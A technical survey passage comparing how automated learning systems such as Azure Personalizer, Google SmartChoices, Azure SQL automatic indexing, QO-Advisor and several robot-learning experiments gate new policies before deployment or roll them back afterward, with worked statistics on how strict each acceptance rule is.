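Microsoft offered the same technology to other companies as the Custom Decision Service. According to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this pilot service became Azure Personalizer. An application sent Personalizer a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, such as products to promote. Personalizer returned one, and the application later sent back a reward between 0 and 1, which the operator had defined.

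Microsoft's Personalizer retrained its model every minute, every 15 minutes or every hour, as the operator chose. According to Microsoft's *How Personalizer works*, the new model then went straight to the part of the service that picked the actions. Neither that page nor Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* describes a test that a new model had to pass before it was used.

The second kind of update, Auto-Optimize, did have a gate. It replaced the *learning settings*, which control how the model learns from data, such as how much each new record changes the model. Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* also calls these settings a "learning policy", although they do not map a situation to an action. Because they affect every policy that the service trains afterwards, bad learning settings could do more damage than one bad model, which the service would retrain within the hour.

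Auto-Optimize ran periodically, at times that the service determined. Microsoft explains that it normally used the last two weeks of an application's data. If the application had sent less than about 20 megabytes in that time, Auto-Optimize went further back until it had enough data or reached the oldest stored records. It searched for new settings and used off-policy evaluation to estimate the average reward that each would have earned. It applied a new set only if two conditions held:

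1. The new settings had a higher average reward over the evaluation period than the current settings.
2. The lower bound of their 95% confidence interval was above the lower bound of the current settings' interval.

Auto-Optimize was on by default for new applications, although Microsoft still classed it as a preview feature that might change. Microsoft recommended leaving it on in most cases. Auto-Optimize was especially useful to companies that ran many copies of Personalizer, such as one for each online shop they hosted, because they didn't have to tune each copy by hand.

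The operator chose what to reward and could switch Auto-Optimize off, but Microsoft set the two conditions, which determined how much evidence of a higher reward justified a change. Operators that left the feature on were subject to the same conditions whether or not they could tolerate frequent mistakes.

### How strict the acceptance rule was

Microsoft describes Personalizer's criteria for applying new settings as "strict". If the incumbent settings have an estimated reward of 0.30 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.32) and a candidate has an estimate of 0.33 (0.285 to 0.375), Personalizer accepts the candidate, because its estimate and the lower end of its interval are both higher than the incumbent's.

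Two stricter rules would reject the candidate. One requires its lower bound (0.285) to exceed the incumbent's estimate (0.30). The other, as in the Safe Exploration Algorithm, requires its lower bound to exceed the incumbent's upper bound (0.32).

If the two estimates are independent and their errors are roughly normal, the standard error is about 0.010 for the incumbent and 0.023 for the candidate. The standard error of the difference is

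√(0.010² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.025

The candidate's lead of 0.03 is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. With no other reason to favour either policy, the probability that the candidate is really worse is about 12%.

The table shows how often each rule would accept a new candidate, assuming the intervals always have these widths. The middle column is for a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the last column is for one that is truly better by 0.03.

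| What the rule requires | Accepts an equally good candidate | Accepts a candidate that is better by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalizer's two conditions | 16% | 58% |
| Lower bound above the incumbent's estimate | 4% | 27% |
| Lower bound above the incumbent's upper bound | 0.5% | 8% |

The strictest rule would almost never replace good settings with worse ones, but it would also reject 92% of these improvements. Personalizer's rule would accept more than half of them and still prevent most large losses, since a candidate that was truly worse by 0.02 would pass only about 4% of the time. Personalizer's rule may well be the better choice for a shop that wants the highest average reward and can reverse a mistake.

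The rule's second condition adds protection only when the candidate's interval is wider than the incumbent's. Suppose both intervals extend 0.02 on either side of the estimate, and the incumbent's lower bound is 0.28. A candidate with an estimate of 0.301 has a lower bound of 0.281, so it passes, even though the probability that it is worse is about 47%. The candidate's interval would usually be wider, because most of the logged choices are the incumbent's. But as data accumulate, both intervals shrink, and the rule gets closer to picking the policy with the higher estimate.

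The first condition matters in the opposite case, when a candidate has a better lower bound than the incumbent but would probably reduce the average reward. For example, it rejects a candidate with an estimate of 0.29 and an interval from 0.285 to 0.295.

For a real comparison, the 12% figure may be too high, because both estimates use records of the same visitors and so often rise and fall together. If their correlation were 0.5, the probability that the candidate is worse would fall to about 7%. The figure may also be too low, because the search and the estimates, as Microsoft describes them, cover the same past period, without the separate test set that High Confidence Policy Improvement uses. If the search tried twenty candidates that were all as good as the incumbent, with independent errors of the size used here, the highest estimate would average about 0.34, so a score of 0.33 would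 be no evidence of an improvement.

Microsoft says the criteria draw on research into Seldonian algorithms. Unlike those algorithms, Personalizer's rule did not let the operator set the limits or the permitted error rate. It also compared the candidate only with the current settings, so it could miss a slow decline. The reports showed each result as a percentage of the baseline's reward, so an operator who read them could have noticed such a decline.

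### Undoing a change in Personalizer

Auto-Optimize kept a history of up to 24 runs. For each run, the operator could see when it ran, what data it used, how the baseline, the current settings and the best new settings scored, and whether Personalizer had made a change. The operator could also download the settings from any of these runs or apply them again.

This allowed an operator to reverse a change by hand, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't describe any automatic check that restored the old settings if the new ones failed to deliver the predicted reward. A later run could replace disappointing settings if it found better ones, but this would be a new choice based on past data, and the operator couldn't control when the run happened.

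Restoring old settings also didn't restore the old policy, because the settings determine how the model learns and what it has learned is stored in the model itself. Microsoft's *How to manage model and learning settings* explains how to export both for backup, but gives instructions for importing only the settings. It also describes how to reset the settings to their original values or clear the model and start again.

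Because Auto-Optimize periodically overwrote the settings, Microsoft advised operators who needed an audit trail to save copies themselves. An operator who didn't do this and noticed a problem only after more than 24 further runs might have had no record of the settings that had worked well.

Personalizer had a fallback called Apprentice mode, in which the service always returned the application's own default action and kept learning in the background. In its guidance on responsible use, Microsoft suggested switching to this mode temporarily if rewards dipped, and recommended frequent offline evaluations "to maintain oversight". Both steps required a person to check the results, although Auto-Optimize was meant to save people that kind of work.

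Microsoft also gave operators inconsistent guidance on how far to trust the estimates. It warned on the Auto-Optimize page that the past period might not represent the future, but stated on a page about learning settings that settings with better rewards in an offline evaluation "will yield better results" online.

Microsoft also warned operators about badly chosen rewards. Its example was a video site that bases the reward on the percentage of each video that people watch. Personalizer would then tend to favour short videos, because people are more likely to finish them. An automatic rollback based on the same reward would leave such a policy in place.

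Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and announced later that month that the service would retire on 1 October 2026 (*Updates Archives*, 2023; *Ending Support in 2026*). It recommended that customers move to learning-loop, its open-source project. Customers who moved had to run the loop themselves, including making decisions about updates that Microsoft had previously made for them.

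### Google's SmartChoices

*SmartChoices* (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that lets engineers replace hand-written rules in software with learned policies. A program might use it to decide which videos to keep in a cache or how many processor threads to give a task. The operators are the engineers who own the program, and they describe the situation, the possible actions and the feedback, and add fewer than ten lines of code. SmartChoices handles training, evaluation and deployment.

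Every request to SmartChoices must include a default action, which is usually what the program would have done without SmartChoices. The program takes this action until the first learned policy is ready, and falls back to it whenever the policy produces a detectable error, such as an infinite predicted reward. The fallback requires no human decision, and it needs no network connection because the policy runs on the same machine as the program.

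This fallback protects the program when a policy fails with an error, but it doesn't activate when a policy runs normally and keeps choosing the wrong videos for the cache. To catch such a policy, the service can use the exploration records to estimate how a policy that always chose the default action would have performed. The operator can then require a candidate to do better than the old rule.

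The service trains new policies as data arrive and evaluates each one on records held back from training. Operators write the validation rules that a policy must pass before it is deployed. They can apply the rules to separate parts of the data, so a policy that does well overall can still fail if it does badly in one region. Golovin and colleagues note that Microsoft's Decision Service can also make deployment depend on off-policy evaluation, although the 2016 account of its use at MSN does not describe this being done.

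Operators keep the rules in a configuration file with their source code, so a team can require a colleague to review changes to the rules, as it would for changes to the program. Unlike Personalizer's customers, these operators can adjust the gate to suit their application. They can also set it badly, and many of them lack expertise in machine learning because Google designed the system for non-specialists.

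Programs refer to a policy by a tag, such as "live". When a new policy passes validation, the service points the tag to it. Many operators use the "live" tag for all their traffic, so each validated policy takes over all of it immediately. Others send new policies to a test environment first, or include them in their usual canary releases.

In an emergency, an operator can return a tag to its previous state with a single command. This is a true rollback because it restores the earlier policy itself, not just the settings that produced it. But somebody has to notice the problem and give the command. If automatic updates continue, the next policy to pass validation could presumably replace the restored one, even if it learned from the same faulty data, so the operator may also need to stop the updates or correct the validation rules.

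SmartChoices also alerts the operator when no new policy has passed validation for a long time, when data is missing, when training produces numerical errors, and when programs are falling back to the default action. The examples of alerts that Golovin and colleagues give don't include one for a fall in reward after deployment, which a performance-based rollback would need to detect.

These safeguards apply to the version of SmartChoices that trains policies in a central service. Another version trains the policy inside the program and can update it in about 200 milliseconds. Golovin and colleagues don't describe the same validation, alerts or tags for that version, so these faster updates probably go through fewer checks.

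### What Google's operators control

A flight-search service used SmartChoices to decide how many threads should work on each query. More threads can make a search faster but use more processing power, so the engineers set SmartChoices to minimise a weighted combination of search time and processing power. When the policy launched, average search time fell by 25% and 99th-percentile search time fell by 16%, while the use of processing power didn't rise significantly.

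An advertising system used SmartChoices to decide when to replace the advertisement on someone's device. Each replacement requires an auction among advertisers, which wastes computing power if nobody looks at the screen before the next auction. The operators configured SmartChoices to run as few auctions as possible while keeping the average number of advertisement views per request above a threshold. They set different thresholds for Android, iOS and desktop computers.

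At first, the number of auctions fell by 12% with no change in revenue. The operators then made devices request new advertisements more often and adjusted the threshold, which increased views by 4.8% and auctions by 2.2%. They could change the threshold and see what happened, so they had substantial control over the result without approving each policy. Viewers influenced the policy only through the system's record of what they viewed.

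The flight-search engineers gave each measure a weight, while the advertising team set a minimum for one measure. With fixed weights, a policy may let search times rise if processing power becomes harder to save, even though nobody decided that slower searches were acceptable. If operators set a limit instead, such as a minimum, the service changes the weights to stay within it. Golovin and colleagues found that operators tend to prefer limits because limits make the system's behaviour easier to reason about.

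The limits apply only to averages, however, and SmartChoices has to learn from experience how much each action counts toward them. Golovin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't entirely avoid breaking the limits while it learns. They say it is not meant for high-stakes individual decisions, such as choosing medical treatments. A better average doesn't help a patient who receives the wrong treatment, though it can make up for some slower searches in the flight-search service.

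## Azure SQL Database: changes made first and reversed if queries slow down

Azure SQL Database, a database service in Microsoft's cloud, can automatically change a customer's database, measure whether queries run faster, and undo the change if they don't. It changes *indexes*, structures that speed up searches. An index doesn't map a situation to an action, so the service doesn't deploy learned policies in the strict sense. But it automatically reverses changes based on measured performance, a feature that the published accounts of the Decision Service, Personalizer and SmartChoices don't describe. Das, Grbic and colleagues report in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* that by 2019 the service was recommending indexes for every database it hosted and creating them automatically for a large fraction.

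### Why a new index can slow a query down

A database index works much like the index of a book. An index on the customer number, for example, lets the database find one customer's orders without reading the whole orders table. Each index takes up storage, and the database has to update it whenever someone adds or changes a row, so indexing everything would be wasteful.

The database's query optimizer chooses a *query plan*, the series of steps used to answer a query. Software that recommends indexes uses the optimizer to estimate the resources each query would need if a certain index existed, without building the index. It then recommends the indexes that would reduce resource use the most by these estimates.

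These estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a shop has a million customers, 2% of them in Paris and 5% in France, and a query asks for all orders from customers in Paris, France. An optimizer that treats city and country as independent estimates that 0.1% of customers match, or 1,000. But everyone in Paris is also in France, so the true number is 20,000. Reading the whole orders table takes 5,000 units of work, and looking up one customer's orders through a new index takes 1 unit. The optimizer estimates that the index will cut the work from 5,000 units to 1,000, so it switches to separate lookups. The query then takes 20,000 units, four times as much as before.

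*Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated lookups of this kind, usually after the optimizer had underestimated the number of rows, caused most of the serious slowdowns it examined. *AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) compared estimated and measured costs for query plans from standard benchmarks and several customers' databases. In about 20–30% of the cases where the optimizer predicted a lower cost, the measured cost was higher. For several plans, the predicted cost was two to ten times lower, but the measured cost at least doubled.

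### Create, compare, keep or revert

Microsoft's documentation describes the following cycle:

1. The software identifies an index that might speed up the database's queries. It makes no recommendation if it estimates that the index would bring the database above 90% of its maximum size, or if the table is larger than 10 gigabytes.
2. It waits for a quiet period and builds the index. Once it has started, it doesn't pause, even if the database gets busy.
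3. It compares the performance of queries before and after the change. This takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, and longer for queries that run less often.
4. It keeps the index if performance has improved significantly. Otherwise it removes the index, and it does so immediately if it detects a slowdown during the comparison.

Azure SQL Database also removes a new index that makes no difference to query performance. This rule is stricter than reversing only harmful changes, and it is sensible because a useless index still takes up space and slows down writes.

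Google's engineers warn against before-and-after comparisons because so much else changes over time. This is less of a problem for databases, since applications send the same queries repeatedly with different values filled in. If a shop has half as many visitors on Tuesday as on Monday, its database does less work in total, but the software can still compare how much work one run of the same query takes on each day. Ding and colleagues recommend measuring CPU time rather than elapsed time, which depends more on what else the machine is doing. They compared medians of several runs and usually ignored differences of less than 20%.

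Changes in the data can still distort the comparison. A query for the day's orders reads more rows on the busiest shopping day of the year, with or without a new index. Because of the 72-hour limit, the comparison will also usually miss a report that runs once a month, so an index that slows that report down can pass.

Ding and colleagues also describe tuning indexes in rounds, with a limit on how much any query's cost may rise in each round, such as 20%. Like a gate that compares each policy only with the one before, this rule allows performance to decline gradually. Four rounds at the 20% limit could double a query's cost.

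### How often the service had to reverse a change

The service reverted about 11% of the indexes it created because they slowed down queries in live databases, according to Wu and colleagues, who cite the paper by Das and colleagues. Microsoft's documentation nevertheless describes the service's tuning operations as "fully safe" and a fall in performance as "unlikely".

The 11% leaves out slowdowns that the service did not detect, and it may include some good indexes that the service removed because something else slowed the queries at the same time. It is also hard to compare with the 20–30% that Ding and colleagues found, because they counted plans for single queries, while one index can affect many queries.

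### Predicting slowdowns before creating the index

If software could predict these slowdowns, fewer customers would experience them. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier that compares two plans for the same query and predicts whether the new one will use fewer resources, use more, or be too close to call. It made up to five times fewer errors than the optimizer's estimates and eliminated almost all slowdowns in their tests. It worked best on queries similar to those in its training data. Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the classifier, later wrote that learned detectors often do poorly on databases they weren't trained on.

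They looked instead for common causes of slowdowns. They took 724 queries from four benchmarks and ten real workloads, created the indexes that a tuning program recommended for each query, and measured the running time before and after.

| Workloads | Queries | Significantly slower | Total time before | Total time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 724 | 46 | 5.44 hours | 2.88 hours |
| The one with the largest saving | 36 | 0 | 2.43 hours | 0.29 hours |
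| The other 13 | 688 | 46 | 3.01 hours | 2.59 hours |

The new indexes cut the total running time by 47%, but most of that saving came from a single workload. Across the others, the saving was about 14%, and the total time rose in three of them. Adding indexes one at a time didn't prevent slowdowns. In one real workload, the plans after each addition took 53% longer in total than the plans they replaced.

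Wu and colleagues' detector looks for repeated lookups like those in the Paris example. It uses row counts the database recorded while running the old plan. In the example, those records already contain the true count of 20,000 customers, so the detector can recalculate how much work the new plan would take and reject the index before anyone builds it. In the tests, it caught most of the slowdowns and significantly outperformed the learned detectors.

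The detector would miss slowdowns with other causes, such as a new plan that no longer adds up rows early to reduce later work. Wu and colleagues drew their list of causes from 1.2 million pairs of plans, but all came from variations on the same queries, and they acknowledge that other databases may have other problems. The detector also considers one query at a time, so an operator would need a separate check for slower writes. It could reduce reversals, but the service would still need to be able to make them.

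### What the operator controls

The operator here is the customer who runs the database, and can switch three kinds of automatic change on or off, for each database or for a whole server. The service can create indexes, drop indexes, and correct query plans by returning a query to an earlier plan when its current one is slower. By default, only plan correction is on. In Fabric, Microsoft's data analysis platform, index creation is also on by default, so the service can create indexes even if the operator never opens the settings.

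Operators who leave automatic index creation off can review the recommendations and apply them by hand. If they click the Apply button in Microsoft's web portal, the service checks the result as if it had made the change itself, as *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) explains. But if they type the command to create the index, the service doesn't check the result and won't reverse the change if queries slow down.

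Operators decide whether the service may make changes, but Microsoft sets the criteria for keeping them. Its documentation lists no setting for how large a slowdown triggers a reversal or how long the comparison lasts. The option to drop indexes also follows a fixed rule, removing duplicates and, except on the more expensive service tiers, indexes that no query has used for 90 days. These could include an index that exists only to speed up the annual accounts.

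The service keeps a history of its changes for 21 days. Operators can export the history to keep it longer, and they can set up email notifications of recommendations. An operator who does neither and checks once a month will miss about a third of the changes. Infrequent checking may be common. Siddiqui and Wu (2023), in *ML-Powered Index Tuning*, describe minimal monitoring by administrators as one reason automatic indexing in the cloud must avoid slowdowns.

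### Why reversal is cheap

An index contains only copies of data in the table, so dropping it loses no data, and the database can rebuild it later. An index also doesn't change what customers buy or which orders the database records. But a news policy affects which clicks the next policy is trained on, so if the publisher restores an earlier policy, the records produced by the bad one are still in the training data.

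Dropping an index is a crude remedy if the index slows down one query but speeds up ten others. *Automatic Indexing in Oracle*, by Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, describes a more precise one. Oracle's software builds a new index in the live database but hides it from users' queries while a background task tests it on recent queries. If a query improves by more than a set threshold, the software makes the index available to users. If another query then slows down, the software returns that query to its old plan and keeps the index for the rest.

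Oracle's method checks a change before making it and can reverse it afterward. Oracle's engineers decided against testing on a copy of the database because a copy is expensive to store and keep up to date, and replaying all the reads and writes on it is difficult.

### QO-Advisor: checking each change first

Microsoft chose to test changes before deploying them in SCOPE, a system that processes data for many Microsoft products. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which adjusts the plans for SCOPE's recurring jobs. More than 60% of SCOPE jobs recur, running the same operations on new data.

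SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules for building a plan, and different jobs run best with different rules switched on. Once a day, QO-Advisor looks for improvements in four steps:

1. A contextual bandit, hosted by Azure Personalizer, receives a description of a job and chooses one rule to switch on or off, or leaves the rules alone. On average, about ten rules could affect a given job. The bandit's reward depends on how much the change reduces the optimizer's estimated cost.
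2. The optimizer makes a new plan with that change. QO-Advisor discards the change if the estimated cost isn't lower.
3. A testing service runs a sample job with the old and new plans outside production.
4. A separate validation model uses the amount of data read and written in the test to predict the change in processing time, which is CPU and input/output time added up over all machines. QO-Advisor accepts the change if the predicted saving is at least 10%.

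This validation step checks each action the bandit proposes, not its policy as a whole. A badly trained policy would waste testing time, but its proposals would still have to pass validation before they affected a real job.

Zhang and colleagues added the validation model after they tested 950 jobs and found no real correlation between the estimated cost saving and the change in elapsed time. Even among jobs with large estimated savings, more than 40% ran slower. The estimates were still useful for avoiding extremely slow plans. When the researchers ignored them and changed rules at random, some plans were so slow that testing, which normally took half a day, hadn't finished after three days.

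A single test run wasn't reliable either. When the researchers repeated their tests a week later, more than 40% of jobs did worse with the new plan. To find out why, they ran each job ten times without changing any rules. Elapsed time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of the jobs, because of conditions on the shared machines. The validation model uses the amount of data a job reads and writes because it is more stable. On a day of test data, 91% of the jobs that passed the 10% threshold actually used less processing time.

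The next table shows the results for 70 jobs from one workload, compared with the optimizer's default plans. Containers are the units of computing capacity that SCOPE assigns to a job.

| Measure | Change in total | Worst result for a single job |
|---|---|---|
| Processing time | −14.3% | +15% |
| Elapsed time | −8.9% | about +45% |
| Containers used | −52.8% | +10% |

In earlier work with random changes and no validation, the worst increase in processing time was 100%. The gate gave less protection against longer waits because the validation model predicts only processing time, and about a fifth of the jobs took longer to finish. Microsoft considered the results good enough to switch QO-Advisor on by default for this workload in November 2021.

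Undoing a change in SCOPE would also have been easy, since QO-Advisor changes only one rule per job. Zhang and colleagues chose to test first partly because SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, and they feared that if even 1% became slower, complaints could overwhelm the product team. Variation between runs also made slowdowns very hard to detect without extensive repeated testing.

Testing limits how many changes QO-Advisor can accept each day, so Zhang and colleagues planned to try accepting changes first and looking for slowdowns in later runs. How well that works will depend on how often a job runs. If a job's elapsed time typically varies by 20% from run to run, the software needs about 50 runs before a change and 50 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 50 later runs would take seven weeks for a daily job but only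 about two days for an hourly database query, which is within Azure SQL's 72-hour limit.

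## Robot experiments comparing checks before deployment with rollback after it

In *Learning Without Losing Identity*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared checks before deployment with rollback after it on the same robot task. They deliberately damaged a simulated robot's policies and recorded how many of the damaged versions each safeguard caught. Results from Azure SQL Database, which reverses about 11% of the indexes it creates, and QO-Advisor, which tests changes before they reach a real job, don't show which approach protects users better because the two systems do different work.

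### Twelve damaged policies

The robot's task was to bring a peg and a plate together with its two arms and insert the peg into a hole. Four neural networks controlled it in turn. In each of a run's 13 iterations, the software trained all four networks further, which produced a new candidate policy. In iterations 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the candidate with a version they had damaged by adding random noise to the networks' parameters.

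They did four runs, with different random seeds, under each of three arrangements:

- **Gate.** The software tested the candidate and the incumbent on 30 new attempts each. The candidate entered service if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's.
- **No safeguard.** Every candidate entered service.
- **Rollback.** Every candidate entered service, but the software restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations.

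The reward measured progress towards inserting the peg. The researchers didn't use the success rate because the robot succeeded so rarely that the rate could be zero both before and after the damage.

| | Gate | No safeguard | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions that entered service | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Damaged versions caught | 12 | – | 9 |
| Undamaged candidates rejected or rolled back | 22.5% | – | 0% |
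| Average loss of reward in the iteration with the damage | none | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Average iterations until reward recovered | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The difference between 14.5% and 17.6% is probably due to chance, because a damaged version enters service in the same way with or without rollback. In all three arrangements, the learning program had its own check, which restored a network's earlier parameters if its reward fell after retraining, so the label "no safeguard" is not quite accurate.

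### The gate's perfect score and what it cost

The gate's perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch ordinary faults. Qin and colleagues chose a noise level that would push losses well past the gate's 10% limit, and they acknowledge that this choice nearly guaranteed the result. The twelve measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%.

The experiment also favoured the gate because the gate's test attempts used the same simulated task that the robot performed in service. Rollback is most useful when a candidate passes the gate and then fails because conditions have changed, but the experiment included no such candidate. It didn't test the two safeguards together either, so it doesn't show how much rollback would add to a gate.

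The rejections of undamaged candidates are more informative, because the researchers didn't determine them in advance. Each run had ten undamaged candidates, and the gate rejected none in two of the runs, four in the third and five in the fourth, for a total of nine out of 40. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse, but nobody checked which of the nine would have been improvements. An operator can't tell in advance whether the gate will reject none of the undamaged candidates or half of them.

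The gate also needed 60 test attempts per iteration. That is easy in simulation, but on a physical robot someone may have to put the objects back after every attempt.

The same research group looked for a cheaper check. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied simulated robots that perform a chain of skills, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, each with its own network. Replacing one network could change the success rate of the whole chain by up to 52 percentage points. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to accept a replacement, using 48 updates for which they had a reference verdict:

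| Check | Agreement with the reference verdict |
|---|---|
| Retest the whole chain every time | 75% |
| Test only the new network on its own | 75% |
| Test the network on its own, and retest the chain if the result is close | 81% |

The third method needed half as much retesting as the first. Even full retesting gave a different result from the reference verdict on a quarter of the updates, partly because it allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. The reference verdict counted any update that didn't improve the success rate as a regression.

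A pre-deployment check that makes few errors may still not choose the best policy. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that accepts a new robot policy immediately if it is much better than the best so far and tests it again if the gain is smaller. With 100 test attempts per policy and success rates near 50%, immediate acceptance requires a gain of about 20 percentage points. In simulation, the strictest version of the check wrongly accepted only 0.001 policies per run. But in one series of policies from a single training run, the last policy did better than the one chosen by any method based on measured scores, by 5.6 to 10.0 points. If training usually improves a policy, the newest version may be a better choice than one that scored highest partly by luck.

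### Losses that rollback ignores

Rollback caught all three damaged versions in three of the runs and none in the fourth. In that run the losses were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the rule's 15% tolerance. If the rule had measured losses against the mean of the preceding three iterations instead of the median, the third loss would have been 19.2%, enough to trigger a rollback.

To find out which losses the rule would catch, Qin and colleagues added different amounts of noise to the final policy from each run and tested each amount three times per policy. A negative loss in the table means that reward was higher than the baseline.

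| Amount of noise | Average loss, from the least to the most affected policy | Rollbacks triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.3% to −0.5% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.1 | −3.0% to 4.2% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 (as in the main experiment) | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 of 12 |

The rule never triggered when there was no noise, which is good evidence that false alarms are uncommon. It also never triggered at a noise level of 0.2, although one policy lost 12.7% of its reward on average. This follows from the threshold. If an operator tolerates losses of up to 15%, a policy that is 12% worse will stay in service indefinitely without the software reporting a problem.

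Qin and colleagues attribute the three misses to losses that happened to fall just under the 15% threshold, but that may be only part of the explanation. In the later test, the policy from that run lost 18.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With that distribution, a loss would fall below 15% about a quarter of the time, so the probability of three misses in a row would be less than 2%. The policies that the researchers damaged earlier in the run may also have been less sensitive to noise than the final one.

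The rule can also miss a gradual decline, because its baseline moves with the policy. A gate that compares each policy only with the one before has the same weakness. If reward falls by 7% in every iteration, each new reward is about 13.5% below the median of the previous three, so the rule never triggers.

### Why rollback didn't speed up recovery

Rollback couldn't start until the software had measured a loss, which took a full iteration. By the next iteration, the runs without a safeguard had usually recovered too. The learning program had trained the damaged networks on another 200,000 simulated actions, and its own check on each network may also have helped. One of the twelve losses without rollback was not recovered in the time available, which is the only sign that rollback helped. The average recovery time of 0.9 iterations excludes that case.

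Further training probably repaired this damage easily because the reward and the training data were sound. If a faulty sensor had corrupted the data, more training could have made the policy worse.

Training can also go wrong without any outside fault, because a policy that performs badly collects poor data, and the next policy learns from that data. In *Ctrl-Z*, Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019) interrupted this cycle by restoring earlier policies during training. After every 30 training attempts, their software tested the current policy on 20 more and compared each of those 20 rewards with each of the 20 from every earlier version, giving 400 pairs per version. If the current policy had the higher reward in fewer than 10% of the pairs with any earlier version, the software restored the version that beat it by the widest margin.

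This rule reacts only to severe failures. If the rewards of both policies are normally distributed with the same spread, the average reward has to fall by about 1.8 standard deviations to trigger it.

Dasagi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, after randomly changing the learning algorithms' settings to between 50% and 150% of their usual values. The method improved the results of DDPG, an algorithm known to be unstable, on five of the tasks, but made little difference to TD3, which is more stable. These results and those of Qin and colleagues suggest that reversal is most valuable when a system can't recover through further training.

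Ctrl-Z does not identify why a policy failed. The restored policy does not learn from the test result, so it could fail the same way again.

### Testing a candidate while the robot works

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* describes ROBO-COP, a system that tests each candidate during the robot's normal work. A language model, the orchestrator, writes short programs for each task. These programs combine scripted motions with calls to a learned policy, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" into movements. After each attempt, the system saves notes on what worked and what failed.

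A language model also decides when the system has enough useful data to train a new candidate, and it names up to four target skills that the candidate should improve. The candidate then gets a trial of up to 25 attempts, or ten on a physical robot, with the incumbent and the scripted motions as fallbacks. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it meets three conditions:

1. The robot's overall success rate during the trial is no more than 10 percentage points below its recent rate with the incumbent.
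2. On skills that earlier updates were meant to improve, the candidate's completion rate is no more than 10 points below the incumbent's. The software ignores any skill that the candidate tried fewer than five times.
3. A language model reviews the candidate's attempts at the target skills and confirms that they meet the goal set before training.

The second condition is necessary because the system trains every candidate from the original policy, not from the incumbent. A new candidate could therefore lack a skill that an earlier update added.

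When there is doubt, ROBO-COP keeps the incumbent policy. It discards a candidate that the orchestrator used in fewer than five attempts, and it treats an unreadable answer from the reviewing model as a rejection. The reviewer can end a trial early if the candidate keeps failing, but it can't approve a candidate early.

The researchers set the margins, the length of the trial, and a maximum of three training attempts per task. Within those limits, language models decided when to train and whether the target skills were good enough. People had to reset the physical robots between attempts, but they didn't approve the updates.

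### How much a short trial can show

A trial of 25 attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Suppose the robot succeeds 70% of the time with the incumbent, and the software has measured this over 30 attempts. If the candidate makes no difference, it will fail the first condition about 20% of the time. If it lowers the true success rate to 50%, it will pass about 23% of the time. The other two conditions may catch some of these bad candidates, but the second often relies on little data, and the third depends on a language model's judgement.

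Another robot-learning system had the same problem with small samples. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that its automatic rule reversed 18% of edits to a policy. The rate was between 5% and 15% on tasks with one object, but 37% on a syringe-packing task, where the rule allowed a margin of only two objects out of eight. If a drop of two objects is enough to trigger the rule and the robot succeeds half the time, an edit that changes nothing has a 23% chance of triggering it. The real rate of unnecessary reversals may be higher, because the rule compares each edit with the best version so far, whose score may be partly due to luck.

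### ROBO-COP's results

The researchers tested ROBO-COP on ten simulated tasks, such as sorting blocks and putting fruit into a bowl. They compared it with two similar systems, one that kept its original policy throughout and one that trained a new policy every 30 attempts and deployed it without any check. Each system made 100 attempts at each task while learning, then 50 test attempts with its policy and notes fixed.

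ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of test attempts, compared with 65.8% for unchecked updates and 64.8% for the frozen policy. It trained 12 candidates and rejected five. The table shows the test results, with ROBO-COP's decisions in chronological order.

| Task | Decisions on candidates | Frozen policy | Unchecked updates | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | adopted | 6% | 42% | 60% |
| Recycle cup clutter | adopted, adopted | 34% | 38% | 66% |
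| Recycle sort | rejected, adopted | 30% | 58% | 50% |
| Return the misplaced object | rejected, adopted | 92% | 50% | 86% |
| Biggest fruit | rejected, adopted | 90% | 82% | 76% |
| Bananas out of bin | adopted | 90% | 88% | 72% |
| Restack a can | rejected, rejected | 32% | 26% | 62% |
| Three tasks without training (average) | – | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| All ten tasks (average) | | 64.8% | 65.8% | 73.8% |

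The test attempts during learning don't seem to have reduced the robot's success at its normal work. Over the 100 learning attempts, the robot succeeded 73.2% of the time with ROBO-COP, 70.3% with unchecked updates and 68.7% with the frozen policy.

The results support checking updates, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the checks, because ROBO-COP also chose when to train, unlike the system with unchecked updates. ROBO-COP rejected its first candidate on four tasks, and unchecked updates did worse than the frozen policy on three of them. This suggests that the rejections prevented losses, although the two systems had trained different candidates on different data.

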